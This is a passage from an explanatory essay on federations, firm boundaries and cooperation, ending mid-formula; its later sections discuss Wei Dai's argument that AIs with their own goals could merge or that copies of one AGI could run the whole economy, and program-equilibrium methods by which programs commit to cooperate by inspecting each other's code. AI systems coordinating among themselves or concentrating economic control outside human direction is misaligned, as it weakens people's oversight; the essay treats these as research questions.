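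But the threat alone can't explain why the cantons federated in 1848 and not two centuries earlier. The Swiss had fought four religious wars between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries and gone back to a loose league each time. By 1848 several cantons had industrialised, and manufacturers wanted to trade across cantonal borders without barriers. Democratic ideas had also spread since the French Revolution. Not all the cantons accepted the bargain freely, since those that voted against the constitution had to join anyway.

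### Which threats count?

The political scientist A. H. Birch soon tested Riker's conditions against Nigeria, East Africa and Malaysia. He proposed that leaders may also federate to deter internal threats. Malaya's prime minister, for example, wanted to unite with Singapore partly because he feared that communists would take power there. Riker accepted this amendment in the 1970s.

The amendment covers more cases but makes the theory harder to refute. The philosopher Preston King pointed out that almost every government has some enemy at home or abroad. A scholar can therefore emphasise the threat when a federation forms and play it down when one fails. Rufus Davis, another critic, added that security concerns are present in every kind of union, including ordinary alliances, so they can't explain why some states choose a federation.

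Joseph Parent narrowed the claim in *Uniting States* (2011), arguing that states unite voluntarily when a threat is severe, likely to last and roughly equal for all of them, and when leaders can use a crisis to persuade the public. These conditions make sense if union is a last resort. States can meet a mild or passing danger with an alliance, which requires them to give up less, and a state that is less exposed than its neighbours has little reason to give up its independence to protect them. Few cases meet all the conditions. This fits the rarity of voluntary unions but leaves little evidence for testing the theory.

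### Federations made without a bargain

India's federation was not the result of an agreement among its units, as B. R. Ambedkar told the constituent assembly when he presented the draft constitution in November 1948. By then the government had already absorbed nearly all of the 568 princely states, some of them under coercion.

Stepan (1999), in *Federalism and Democracy*, calls this holding-together federalism. A central government gives powers to regions because it expects the country to break up otherwise. Spain and Belgium also federated this way. Stepan contrasts these cases with coming-together federations, the kind Riker described, such as the United States, Switzerland and Australia. The two kinds tend to have different rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, coming-together federations typically limit the centre and stop majorities from overriding a member.

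Those limits can make it harder to hold a country together. Between 1962 and 1987 India created six new states in its north-east, where some groups were using violence to demand independence. The six had barely 1% of India's population. If India had given every state equal representation in the upper house, as the United States does, the six would have received a quarter of the votes, and Stepan thinks the other states would never have agreed to create them.

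He describes a third kind of federation, which a non-democratic power puts together by force. Riker counted the Soviet Union as the result of a bargain, but the Red Army had conquered Azerbaijan, Georgia and Armenia. In Azerbaijan, a former prime minister and a former head of the army were executed a week after accepting the supposed bargain.

Germany and Italy both unified in the same period under a militarily dominant state, but only Germany became a federation. Prussia annexed some of the states it defeated in 1866, including Hanover, and brought others into a federation that became the German Empire in 1871. Piedmont absorbed the other Italian states into a unitary kingdom. Daniel Ziblatt's *Structuring the State* (2006) argues that the difference lay in the smaller states. Those in Germany had constitutions, parliaments and administrations that could collect taxes and keep order, so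 Prussia could leave them to govern. Most of the Italian states were much weaker, and the southern kingdom collapsed when Garibaldi invaded in 1860, so Piedmont had few governments it could usefully share power with. A threat or an ambition to expand may therefore explain why states unite without explaining why they choose a federation.

### Fear of a partner

Chad Rector's *Federations* starts from the same gap in Riker's theory. States that want security or trade can get it through an alliance or a customs union and keep their independence. Rector argues that they federate when looser cooperation would leave some of them open to extortion by the others.

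Suppose a small colony could spend 100 on a railway to a larger neighbour's port and earn 150 from the trade. Once the colony has built the railway, the neighbour can threaten to close the port unless it gets most of the 150. The colony can't recover what it spent, so it might give in. If it expects to keep less than 100, it won't build the railway, and both sides lose the trade. A treaty may not reassure the colony, because the neighbour could withdraw from it more easily than it could escape a federal constitution with courts and a common customs policy.

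In this account, vulnerable states refuse ordinary cooperation and insist on a federal constitution, and stronger states agree because they also want the gains from cooperating. Rector applied the idea to Australia in *What Australian federation can teach us about the future of world politics* (2003). Six colonies federated in 1901, when no foreign power was about to attack them, and a common market was one of the main attractions. New Zealand had taken part in early talks but stayed out. Rector also discusses failed unions in East Africa and the Caribbean.

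Rector's explanation improves on Riker's by distinguishing a federation from an alliance. But it is easy to apply in hindsight, because almost any two trading partners could harm each other somehow. Rector's theory needs a measure of vulnerability from before the negotiations, just as Riker's needs an independent measure of threat.

### The European Union

A military threat is not enough to make states federate. Western Europe faced one in the early 1950s but did not federate. Six countries signed a treaty for a European army in 1952, but the French parliament refused to ratify it in 1954. By then NATO, with American troops and nuclear weapons, was already protecting the six countries, so they had less need to federate.

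European integration went much further after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The single market opened in 1993, and eleven countries adopted a common currency in 1999. In a 1975 chapter, Riker predicted that the European Economic Community wouldn't become a federal union without a significant threat, according to Wikisum's *Riker*, graduate students' notes on the chapter. The anonymous note-taker considers this prediction "flat wrong".

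That judgment is too harsh, because the EU is still not a federation in Riker's sense. EU law overrides national law in the fields it covers, but the EU has no army. Its regular budget is only about 1% of its members' combined income, and any member can veto a common tax or most decisions on foreign policy. R. Daniel Kelemen and Kathleen McNamara argued in 2022 that the EU developed unevenly because its members were building a market rather than preparing for war. On that view, Riker underestimated how far states can integrate without a threat, but he was right that they would stop short of pooling taxes and armies.

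Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 should therefore have pushed the EU towards a common defence, and to some extent it did. Danish voters ended their country's exemption from EU defence policy that June. The EU began paying for weapons for Ukraine through a fund outside its regular budget, and in May 2025 its governments approved up to €150 billion in loans for buying arms, mostly through joint purchases. But the borrowing governments have to repay the loans, and the weapons go to their own armies. Finland and Sweden, which were already in the EU, responded to the invasion by joining NATO.

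The EU created its largest joint borrowing programme in response to the pandemic, not to Russia. Its members agreed in 2020 to borrow €750 billion together, partly to fund grants. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has made the EU more active in defence, but it still has no army or power to tax. The threat is also uneven, since Estonia borders Russia and Portugal is more than 2,000 kilometres away. On Parent's theory, this unevenness would make a full union less likely.

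### When the threat fades or was never shared

According to the student notes on Riker, he expected federations to break up only when there was no significant threat. The West Indies Federation fits this expectation. Ten British colonies in the Caribbean formed it in 1958, while Britain was still responsible for their defence. The federal government was poor and couldn't tax incomes. Jamaica had about half the population and feared that a stronger federal government would tax it to benefit smaller islands. In a 1961 referendum, 54% of Jamaican voters chose to leave. Trinidad, the next largest member, then left too, and the federation ended in 1962.

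Malaysia doesn't fit the idea that an outside threat keeps states federated. Singapore joined in September 1963, when Indonesia was already opposing the new federation with armed raids. The raids were still going on in August 1965, when Malaysia's leaders forced Singapore out. Singapore's mostly Chinese population and its ruling party's ambitions on the mainland had alarmed the Malay leaders of the federal government, and the two sides also disagreed about taxes and a promised common market. According to Wikisum, Riker lists the attempt to include Singapore among projects that failed because the necessary conditions were absent. But Indonesian troops were attacking Malaysia at the time, so this is a good example of the flexibility that King complained about. Defending against the threat also didn't require a single state, since Malaysia and Singapore agreed to help defend each other in their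 separation agreement.

Yugoslavia lost an outside threat before it broke up. It had feared a Soviet invasion since its leader, Tito, quarrelled with Stalin in 1948, but by the late 1980s Tito was dead and the Soviet danger was disappearing. Other causes were present too, including a debt crisis and Serbia's takeover of half the votes in the federal presidency. Each republic held multi-party elections in 1990, but the country as a whole never did. Stepan considers it especially dangerous to hold regional elections before countrywide ones, because politicians can win power by appealing to one nationality before any countrywide party exists to compete with them.

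He also compares all nine communist states in Europe. By 1999 the six unitary ones had become five, because East Germany had joined West Germany, while the three federal ones had become 22. Federal institutions gave regional leaders parliaments, borders and officials that they could use to leave. This comparison doesn't establish that federalism causes break-up, because the most divided countries were also the most likely to become federations. In addition, every long-standing democracy with several territorially based languages and nations was federal, and unitary Sri Lanka had a long civil war.

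The United States had no comparably dangerous neighbour left by 1860, when southern states began to secede. Slaveholders there saw the federal government as the main threat because they feared it would restrict slavery and eventually abolish it. Within weeks of seceding, the states formed their own federation under the threat of war with the rest of the country. The lack of an outside enemy may have made secession less risky, but it doesn't explain the dispute over slavery.

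An outside threat can help persuade states to federate, and it often determines when they do, but their survival as a federation needs a different explanation. Malaysia expelled a member while under attack, and Switzerland and Australia have stayed together through long periods of safety. To stay federated, member governments need continuing reasons to pay their share and respect each other's powers.

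### Rules that enforce themselves

de Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast (2007), in *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia*, describe two dilemmas that every federation faces. If the centre is too weak, states leave the costs to each other and the federation falls apart. If it is too strong, it can take over the states. Solving one problem tends to make the other worse.

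A repeated game shows why states may need a centre. Suppose thirteen states defend themselves jointly without one. Each year, a state can contribute one unit to the common defence. Each unit contributed produces 1.5 units of benefit, which all the states share equally. If every state contributes, each gets 1.5 units, a net benefit of 0.5. If one state shirks while the other twelve contribute, it gets 12 × 1.5 / 13, or about 1.38, which is 0.88 more that year than if it had contributed.

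The other states can punish it by never contributing again, which costs the shirker 0.5 in every later year. If it values each year's benefits at 60% of the previous year's, those losses add up to only 0.75, so it still gains by shirking. With just two states, shirking would gain it 0.25, and the same punishment would deter it. In general, for N states, a benefit of b per unit and a weight of d on next year's benefits relative to this year's, cooperation can last if

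d ≥ (N − b) / (b(N − 1))

With b = 1.5 and d = 0.6, at most six states can sustain cooperation. If the outside threat fades and b falls to 1.2, not even two can.

A central government can replace this fragile arrangement by fining states that don't pay. With thirteen states, a fine of 0.9 is enough if the government catches every shirker, but the fine must be about 1.8 if it catches only half. The American Constitution went further and let Congress collect taxes without asking the states.

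A centre that can fine states for shirking can also fine states that have done nothing wrong, as "Brutus" feared. The states can stop it if enough of them resist together, but a state that resists alone will probably lose, so they need to agree in advance on what counts as an abuse. A constitution can help by setting limits that everyone knows, so that an attack on one state's rights warns the others. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo 2005) calls rules "self-enforcing" when both the centre and the states have an incentive to meet their obligations under them.

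States can resist a federal government more effectively when they act together, whether their cause is good or bad. In 1832 South Carolina declared federal tariffs void within its borders, and no other state joined it. Congress authorised the president to use force but also lowered the tariffs, and South Carolina backed down. In 1861 eleven states resisted together to defend slavery, and it took four years of war to defeat them.

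Russia has had both problems in turn. During the 1990s some regions withheld taxes or ignored federal laws, and Moscow made separate treaties with more than forty regions. These treaties gave each region a reason to protect its own privileges instead of a common set of rules. In 2004 President Vladimir Putin ended direct elections for regional governors, and the regions didn't resist together.

### Rules for leaving

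A state that can leave has some protection against an abusive centre even if no other state will help it. The harder it is to leave, the more the centre can demand before leaving becomes worthwhile. But an easy exit also lets a state threaten to go whenever it has to pay for something it dislikes. Federations have handled this in very different ways:

| Union | Rule for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|
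| European Union | Any member may leave after giving notice | Britain left in 2020 |
| Serbia and Montenegro | Referendum after three years, with 55% needed in Montenegro | Montenegro left in 2006 with 55.5% |
| St Kitts and Nevis | Two thirds of the voters in a referendum on Nevis | 62% voted to leave in 1998, so Nevis stayed |
| Canada | Negotiation after a clear majority on a clear question | No province has left |
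| Soviet Union | A constitutional right, restricted by a 1990 law | The republics left without following that law |
| United States | None in the constitution | The Supreme Court ruled in 1869 that a state can't leave on its own |

Article 50 of the EU treaty, in force since 2009, lets a member leave without the others' permission. Once it gives notice, it has two years to negotiate terms. After that its membership ends with or without a deal, unless every other member agrees to an extension. The deadline tends to favour the members that stay, because the leaver usually has more trade at risk. Britain voted to leave in 2016, gave notice in March 2017 and needed three extensions before it left in January 2020. The process was bitter, but nobody considered using force.

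The Soviet constitution gave every republic the right to secede, but for decades the Communist Party kept any from trying. In April 1990, a month after Lithuania declared independence, the Soviet parliament passed a law that required a two-thirds vote and a transition of up to five years for secession. Lithuania refused to follow the law because it regarded its 1940 annexation as illegal and believed it didn't need permission to leave.

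A 1991 law allowed either of Czechoslovakia's two republics to leave after a referendum, but the country split without holding one. The Czech and Slovak leaders who won the 1992 elections couldn't agree on how much power the federal government should have, and they negotiated a separation. Polls suggested that most people in both republics opposed the separation. That November, the federal parliament voted to dissolve the country and divided most of its property two to one, in line with population.

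## Why do firms not keep merging until only one is left?

Companies merge far more often than countries do, so economists have thousands of cases to study. Companies are also easier to split. A company can sell a division in a few months, while Czechoslovakia had to divide an army and a currency when it split. No company makes everything it uses, and most companies stay small, even though a merger can save two companies the trouble of bargaining with each other and may give them a monopoly.

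Competition law is part of the reason. Since 1914, the United States has restricted mergers that would substantially lessen competition, and many other countries have similar laws. But these laws can't explain why a city has hundreds of separate restaurants, since two neighbouring ones could merge without anyone objecting.

### The cost of using a market

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the British economist Ronald Coase noted that economists usually described the economy as a system coordinated by prices. Inside a company, managers coordinate the work instead. A worker who moves to another department usually does so because a manager told him to, regardless of the wage there. Coase asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production.

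Coase's answer was that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out prices, then negotiate and sign a separate contract for each purchase. Coase called these marketing costs, but economists now call them transaction costs (Essential Scholars, 2023). A firm replaces many contracts with one, in which an employee agrees to follow instructions, within certain limits, for a wage. This is especially useful when the employer doesn't yet know what work will need doing.

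Coase thought that as a firm grows, additional transactions become harder to organise and managers make more mistakes about where to use people and materials, particularly if the firm does many different things in many places. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as using the market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it.

Suppose every market transaction costs $10, while organising transactions inside the firm costs $1 for the first, $2 for the second and so on. The firm will organise ten and leave the rest to the market. If a new technology cuts the market cost to $5, the firm will shrink to five transactions. If the technology instead halves both costs, the firm's size won't change. Coase made a similar point about the telephone, which made it easier to manage distant employees but also to deal with distant suppliers.

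For decades economists cited this theory more than they used it, because almost any arrangement can be justified by assuming the right transaction costs. They needed a way to predict which transactions would be expensive.

### Hold-up

The economist Oliver Williamson looked for the answer in assets that lose much of their value outside one particular relationship. *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle* (Crémer, 2010) gives the example of an oil well. If the oil reaches a refinery through a pipeline across a desert, the well, the pipeline and the refinery are of little use without each other. Once they are in place, any of their owners can threaten to stop work unless the others accept worse terms, which economists call hold-up. A small colony that builds a railway to its neighbour's port runs the same risk. If the oil travels by ship instead, the owner of the well can hire another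 ship or sell to another refinery, so such threats have little effect.

The owners of a well, a pipeline and a refinery can try to agree on terms in advance, but no contract covers everything that might happen over several decades. If one company owns all three, no separate owner can threaten the others to get better terms.

*The Logic of Economic Organization* (Williamson, 1988) supports this with Thomas Palay's study of American railways. Railways carried car parts in extra-large wagons, which any carmaker could use, and secured the parts with racks that each suited only one carmaker. At first the railways owned both. Problems developed over the racks, and the companies shipping the parts came to own most of them.

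The best-known example of hold-up is more doubtful. In 1919 General Motors (GM) bought 60% of Fisher Body and agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years. In 1926 GM bought the rest of the company. The economists Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian argued in 1978 that GM did so because Fisher was holding it up. Coase had considered and rejected this explanation when he studied the industry in the 1930s. He saw that another company, A. O. Smith, supplied carmakers with frames under ordinary contracts. Williamson and Klein replied that making frames probably required less investment tied to a single carmaker than making bodies did.

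In 2000 Coase and several other economists re-examined the records and found that Fisher had built plants close to GM's during the contract. They argued that GM mainly wanted closer coordination and the Fisher brothers' services as managers. Klein later defended a revised version of the hold-up account. The general theory has better support than its most famous case. Many studies have found that companies are more likely to own a supplier when contracts with it would be hard to write, though these findings are mostly correlations.

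### Why a merged firm can't leave its parts alone

Hold-up gives companies a reason to merge, which makes it harder to explain why they stop. Suppose a carmaker buys its brake supplier, tells the managers there to carry on as before, and steps in only when it sees a change that would benefit the company as a whole. The merged company should then do at least as well as the two separate ones, and sometimes better. By the same reasoning, it should buy its tyre supplier next, and eventually every other company. Williamson called the carmaker's policy selective intervention and asked what is wrong with the argument.

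His answer was that head office can't credibly promise to intervene only when it should. If the brake division keeps its own profits, head office can take some of them by lowering the internal price of brakes or by charging the division more for shared costs. The division's managers may also neglect machines they no longer own. Two separate companies could take such a dispute to court, but courts rarely enforce agreements between divisions of the same company.

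Williamson compares the problem to that of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song. Suppose he had told them to untie him only if the ship was in danger. If he then shouted that he saw danger, the crew wouldn't know whether to believe him. Head office can likewise claim that any intervention is necessary.

Companies therefore tend to pay division managers a salary and supervise them more closely. This removes the quarrels over profits, but the managers have less reason to work hard and the company has more bureaucracy. Williamson concludes that a merger is worthwhile only if the danger of hold-up outweighs these drawbacks.

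GM tried to avoid the choice when it bought Electronic Data Systems (EDS), a computer services company, in 1984. It made an unusual effort to preserve the incentives EDS had as a separate business. According to Williamson, this led to a long series of disputes, including over the prices GM proposed to pay for EDS's services. GM made EDS independent again in 1996.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts offered another explanation for the failure of selective intervention, which is that employees spend time lobbying whoever can decide in their favour. A boss would like to promise to ignore them, but they sometimes have useful information, so the promise wouldn't last. Crémer argues that in all the explanations, the owner remains active after the agreement and can't commit to staying out.

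This can be a problem even if the owner means well. In Crémer's 1995 model, a manager works hard partly to prove her ability. An owner who can observe her ability directly will know she is good even after a bad year, so the manager has less to prove and works less. A customer who sees only the results gives her a stronger incentive to work hard.

### Ownership and effort

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart gave the first formal solution to Williamson's puzzle in 1986, and Hart and John Moore extended it. In their property-rights theory, the owner of an asset decides how to use it in any situation the contract doesn't cover. Ownership therefore affects how well each party would do if negotiations broke down, which affects how much effort each puts in beforehand.

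Suppose two managers, A and B, each choose a level of effort, e, at a personal cost of e²/2. If they later cooperate, each manager's effort is worth e. If they don't, it is worth only a share s of that to the manager who made it. They can't specify effort in a contract, so they bargain afterwards and split the gain from cooperating evenly. A manager's own effort then brings in s × e plus half of the remaining (1 − s) × e, which adds up to (1 + s)e/2. After subtracting the cost, the best choice is

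e = (1 + s)/2

The ideal effort is 1, because up to that point the benefit of extra effort outweighs the burden. But both managers choose less, because each bears the whole burden of their own effort and has to share the benefit.

If A and B own separate firms, let s be 0.5 for each, so both choose an effort of 0.75. If A's firm buys B's, A controls all the assets and B controls none. Let s then be 0.9 for A and 0 for B. A's effort rises to 0.95, but B's falls to 0.5. The table gives the total value of their efforts minus the costs, first if both managers' efforts matter equally and then if B's is worth only half as much:

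| Owner | Efforts equally valuable | B's effort worth half as much |
|---|---|---|
| Each owns one firm | 0.938 | 0.586 |
| A owns both | 0.874 | 0.593 |
| B owns both | 0.874 | 0.500 |
| Ideal effort | 1.000 | 0.625 |

When both efforts matter equally, a merger does more harm by discouraging B than good by encouraging A. A should own both firms when B's effort matters much less, which with these numbers means less than about 57% as much as A's.

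The model contains no bureaucracy, and owning a firm gives nobody new information about it. The model also implies that who buys whom can matter. In the second column, a merger is better than separate ownership if A buys B, but worse if B buys A. Williamson disagrees. He expects a merger to weaken both managers' incentives, so it makes little difference which company was the buyer.

### What companies do

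*Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (Lafontaine and Slade, 2007), a survey of the evidence, reports that transactions inside firms in the United States are worth about as much as those in markets. It also reports a consistent pattern in franchising, where independent owners run outlets such as fast-food restaurants under a company's brand. Companies rely more on independent owners when the effort of whoever runs the outlet matters more, and run more outlets themselves when the brand is more valuable. This fits the idea that the party whose contribution matters most should own the outlet.

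Studies have found more franchising where sales vary more, which is the opposite of what the standard model of incentives predicts. In that model, as Lafontaine and Slade present it, someone who dislikes risk should receive a smaller share of the profits when sales are less predictable, so companies should run the riskier outlets themselves and pay the managers a salary.

Ownership also does less to secure supplies than the pipeline example suggests. *Vertical Integration and Input Flows* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson, 2014) studied American companies that own plants at successive stages of production. About half of the earlier-stage plants reported sending nothing to their company's later-stage plants. Atalay and colleagues think such companies mostly share intangible inputs, such as management skills. In support of this, an earlier version of the study, *Why Do Firms Own Production Chains?*,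 reports that a plant begins to resemble its new owner's other plants after a takeover.

Mergers seem to create some value on average, but not reliably. Gregor Andrade, Mark Mitchell and Erik Stafford (2001) found that in American mergers from 1973 to 1998, the combined share value of the two companies rose by about 1.8% around the announcement. Nearly all the gain went to the shareholders of the company being bought. But share prices only measure what investors expect. Steven Kaplan and Michael Weisbach (1992) found that buyers who made large acquisitions from 1971 to 1982 had sold or closed almost 44% of them by the end of 1989. They classed at most half of those sales as failures, because a company may also sell a business that has done well.

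The 1998 merger of the German carmaker Daimler-Benz and the American carmaker Chrysler, a deal worth about $36 billion, was an expensive failure. The companies announced it as a merger of equals, but in 2000 Daimler's chairman, Jürgen Schrempp, told the *Financial Times* that he had always intended Chrysler to become a division. By then Chrysler was losing money and several of its top managers had left. In 2007 DaimlerChrysler sold 80% of Chrysler to an investment firm for $7.4 billion, most of which went into Chrysler itself.

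Chrysler's managers had no practical way to enforce the promised equality after the merger, much as Scotland had no parliament to defend its guarantees after 1707. This fits Williamson's account of promises inside firms. But the two companies also differed in pay, products and habits, and Chrysler faced stronger competition in the American market, so broken promises alone may not explain the failure.

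### Why AIs might merge more easily

In his 2008 message, Dai applied the same trade-off to AIs. Two companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but raises agency costs, which arise when people act for someone whose aims they don't fully share. Agency costs include the cost of supervising managers and the losses when managers pursue their own ends. A company always has agency costs because all its employees have aims of their own.

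Dai argued that merging AIs would avoid this continuing cost, because they would need to check their successor only once. AIs that traded would have to keep bargaining and enforcing their agreements.

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai extended the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. He wrote that human companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. A company whose workers were all AGIs loyal to its chief executive would avoid most of that cost and could grow much larger. These AGIs wouldn't need explicit utility functions, so this could happen even if AIs never merge in the way he first described. Considering efficiency alone, he saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy, and he thought some countries might try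 it.

Dai's argument deals well with Williamson's objection to mergers. Head office and the brake division quarrel because each wants the profits, but parts of an AI that all pursue one goal have no profits to take from each other. Crémer's well-meaning owner would cause no trouble either, because a part that shares the owner's goal has a reason to work without needing to prove itself. Both points assume that every part pursues the shared goal. If the merged AI creates helpers with other aims, agency costs return.

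In the example with two managers, a merged agent would choose the ideal effort of 1 for both jobs. The total would be 1 instead of the 0.938 under separate ownership, a gain of about 7%. But merging can't correct what the parties do beforehand. Suppose two AIs expect to merge and share resources worth 1, and each AI's share will equal its share of their combined spending on weapons. If one spends 0.25, the other does best to spend 0.25 too, so together they use up half of the resources. They can avoid this only by agreeing on the terms before they arm.

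Coase's explanation of why firms stop growing is harder to answer, because it depends partly on mistakes. Copies of an AI that run factories on different continents may share a goal, but they start with different information, so they still have to report to each other and decide what is worth reporting. *Google Tries Selective Intervention?* (Klein, 2010) mentions that the economist Kenneth Arrow also explained the limits of firms by how information moves inside them.

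Peter Klein (a different economist from Benjamin Klein) prefers an explanation based on Ludwig von Mises's 1920 argument that a planned economy couldn't use resources sensibly without market prices. If one firm were the only maker and the only user of a component, it would have no outside price to help it judge what the component was worth. An AI that ran the whole economy would have this problem with almost everything. Dai expects merged monopolies to charge each other internal prices equal to the cost of producing one more unit. But that cost depends on what else the same materials and machines could have produced, which market prices help to reveal. A sufficiently capable AI might work out the cost without them, but a shared goal alone wouldn't be enough.

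### Cheaper trade

AI could also make trade cheaper, which would weaken the case for merging. Suppose trading costs two AIs an amount t each year, and they value each year's costs at a fraction d of the previous year's. Merging costs them M once and nothing afterwards. Merging is then cheaper if

M < t / (1 − d)

With a yearly trading cost of t = 1 and a discount factor of d = 0.95, the agents should merge if building and checking the successor costs less than 20. If better technology cuts the yearly cost of trading to 0.1, they should merge only if it costs less than 2. Dai's argument therefore requires both that the merged agent has no agency costs and that building and checking it costs little compared with the remaining cost of trade.

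In Crémer's reverse version of Williamson's puzzle, two companies that would gain by merging could instead sign a contract to act as if they had merged, so they would never need to merge. Human companies can't write such a contract. AIs that could make binding agreements about a successor's goals might also be able to make them about their own behaviour, and then they could get many of the benefits of a merger while staying separate. Dai thought it would be much easier to check a new AI during its construction than to prove what code an existing one is running. If he is right, merging would still have an advantage.

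Economists who study present-day AI agents have mostly looked at trade. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out that AI agents could very cheaply find prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that people keep to them. An agent can also bargain with many sellers at once and start long before a person would bother, for example by looking in January 2026 for a summer rental in 2027. Shahidi and colleagues expect this to change what companies make themselves and what they buy.

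They don't predict whether companies will become larger or smaller. Coase's reasoning about the telephone applies here too, since AI may also make companies easier to manage. Earlier information technology seems to have favoured separation at least sometimes. Crémer credits it with letting companies split up their production chains more than ever before.

Making trade easier can also create new problems. If AI lets people apply for hundreds of jobs with almost no effort, employers have to sort through far more applications and may find it harder to pick the right person. Sellers may make their prices more confusing to counter buyers' agents. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't. Companies might respond by doing more work in-house, or markets might adopt new rules, such as a charge for each application.

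Dai's AIs own resources and have goals of their own. Shahidi and colleagues leave superintelligence aside and consider agents that act for people and companies. Merging two of these agents doesn't merge the people or companies they work for. If a shopper's agent and a shop's agent became one program, the shopper would still want a low price and the shop a high one. Each would have to trust a program that also worked for the other side, which is an agency cost that Dai's merger was supposed to remove.

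## Is a union held together by shared fate or by commitments that can be checked?

A union can rest on shared fate, in which each party's success depends on the other's, or on commitments, which are promises that somebody can check and enforce. An aphid and its *Buchnera* bacteria share a fate because neither can reproduce unless the other does. A shopper and a shop have conflicting interests, so they rely on contracts and courts to make a deal. Shared fate works even if nobody is watching, but only if the parties depend on each other enough. Commitments can bind strangers or rivals, but they require clear terms, a reliable check and a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating.

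### The stake formula

Researchers who study cooperation call shared fate "fitness interdependence." In *Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence*, Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues (2018) define it as how much organisms affect each other's success in passing on their genes. They compare it to a Ferris wheel, where riders in the same car rise and fall together, while a rider in the opposite car goes down as they go up.

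Unrelated individuals can share a fate, just as relatives can, for example if they raise offspring together or fight in the same army unit. Maasai herders deliberately create such ties through partnerships called *osotua*, in which each partner gives the other livestock when the other is in need and expects no repayment. This makes both herds more likely to survive.

In 2005, the biologist Gilbert Roberts gave a condition for when helping pays:

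sb > c

Here c is the helper's cost, b is the recipient's benefit, and s is the helper's stake, the share of the recipient's gain that comes back to the helper. If s is 0.5, it makes sense to give up one unit when the recipient gains more than two. Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021) point out in *Cooperating to show that you care* that this extends Hamilton's rule from shared genes to any other interest in a partner's welfare. They add that two partners may have unequal stakes in each other, and that someone about to leave a group has a smaller stake in its members.

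Helping can benefit the helper even if the recipient doesn't notice. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, gives the example of a tree that shades the organisms beneath it. They gain by protecting the tree, even though it can't reward them.

### One dilemma, two solutions

The prisoner's dilemma can show how large a stake, or how good a check, cooperation needs. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect:

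| A's choice | B's choice | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |

A gets more by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both defect and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

Suppose each player now adds s times the other's payoff to its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3s and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is at least as good once s reaches 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5s and defecting is worth 1 + s, so s only has to reach 1/4. Roberts's formula gives the same thresholds, because cooperating with a cooperator lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 3, while cooperating with a defector lowers it by 1 and raises the other's by 4. Once s reaches 2/3, cooperating is a best reply to either move.

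With a stake between 1/4 and 2/3, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, so one cooperates and the other exploits it. Unequal stakes can lead to the same outcome. If A's stake is 0.8 and B's is 0.3, A always cooperates and B does best by defecting.

Another version of the game removes the stakes and lets the players inspect each other. With probability q, inspection catches a planned defection in time for the other player to defect too, and the defector gets 1. Otherwise the defector gets 5. Planning to defect against a cooperator therefore gives an average payoff of q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q, which is no better than the 3 from mutual cooperation once q reaches 1/2.

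A check that works half the time is therefore enough only if each player expects the other to cooperate. Defecting is still the best reply to a defector, so two players who expect each other to defect will both do so. Stakes above 2/3 rule out mutual defection.

### Programs that read each other

Economists call a promise credible if keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest when the time comes. The threat of a lawsuit can make a promise credible, so Thomas Schelling considered the right to be sued valuable to a company. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* discusses contracts and other promises that depend on what someone else does, such as a shop's promise to match its competitors' prices. If every shop makes this promise, none can win customers by cutting prices, so they can all charge as much as a monopoly would.

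Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers players who submit computer programs that can read each other's text. van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 article by J. V. Howard. In Tennenholtz's example, a program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets a payoff of 3. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change, which makes this a program equilibrium. They can sustain cooperation this way even if they meet only once and have no stake in each other.

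Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any outcome the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold it to. In the dilemma above, that payoff is 1, so the terms can be very unequal. For example, B could always cooperate while A cooperates only half the time, which would give A an average of 4 and B an average of 1.5.

Comparing text is a fragile test. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one program is in C++ and the other in Python, they will defect against each other. A more robust program cooperates if it can prove that the other one will. Two such programs cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. The reason is a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a formal system can prove that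 a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. A proof that both programs cooperate would make them cooperate, so such a proof exists.

Other programs simulate their opponent and copy what it does, except that they cooperate without simulating, say, 5% of the time. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) compares this approach to tit for tat, which starts a repeated game by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The 5% keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever, because the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that with three players, each simulation starts almost two more on average, so the number of simulations grows exponentially.

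### How shared fate weakens

A party has less of a stake in a partner it can easily replace. Barclay models two partners who each gain b − c from every round of cooperation and have a chance w of another round. One of them is at risk of dropping out, perhaps through injury, and the other can pay to raise the chance that it stays by Δw. If nobody will find out about the help, it is worth paying up to

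(1 − f) × Δw × (b − c) / (1 − w)

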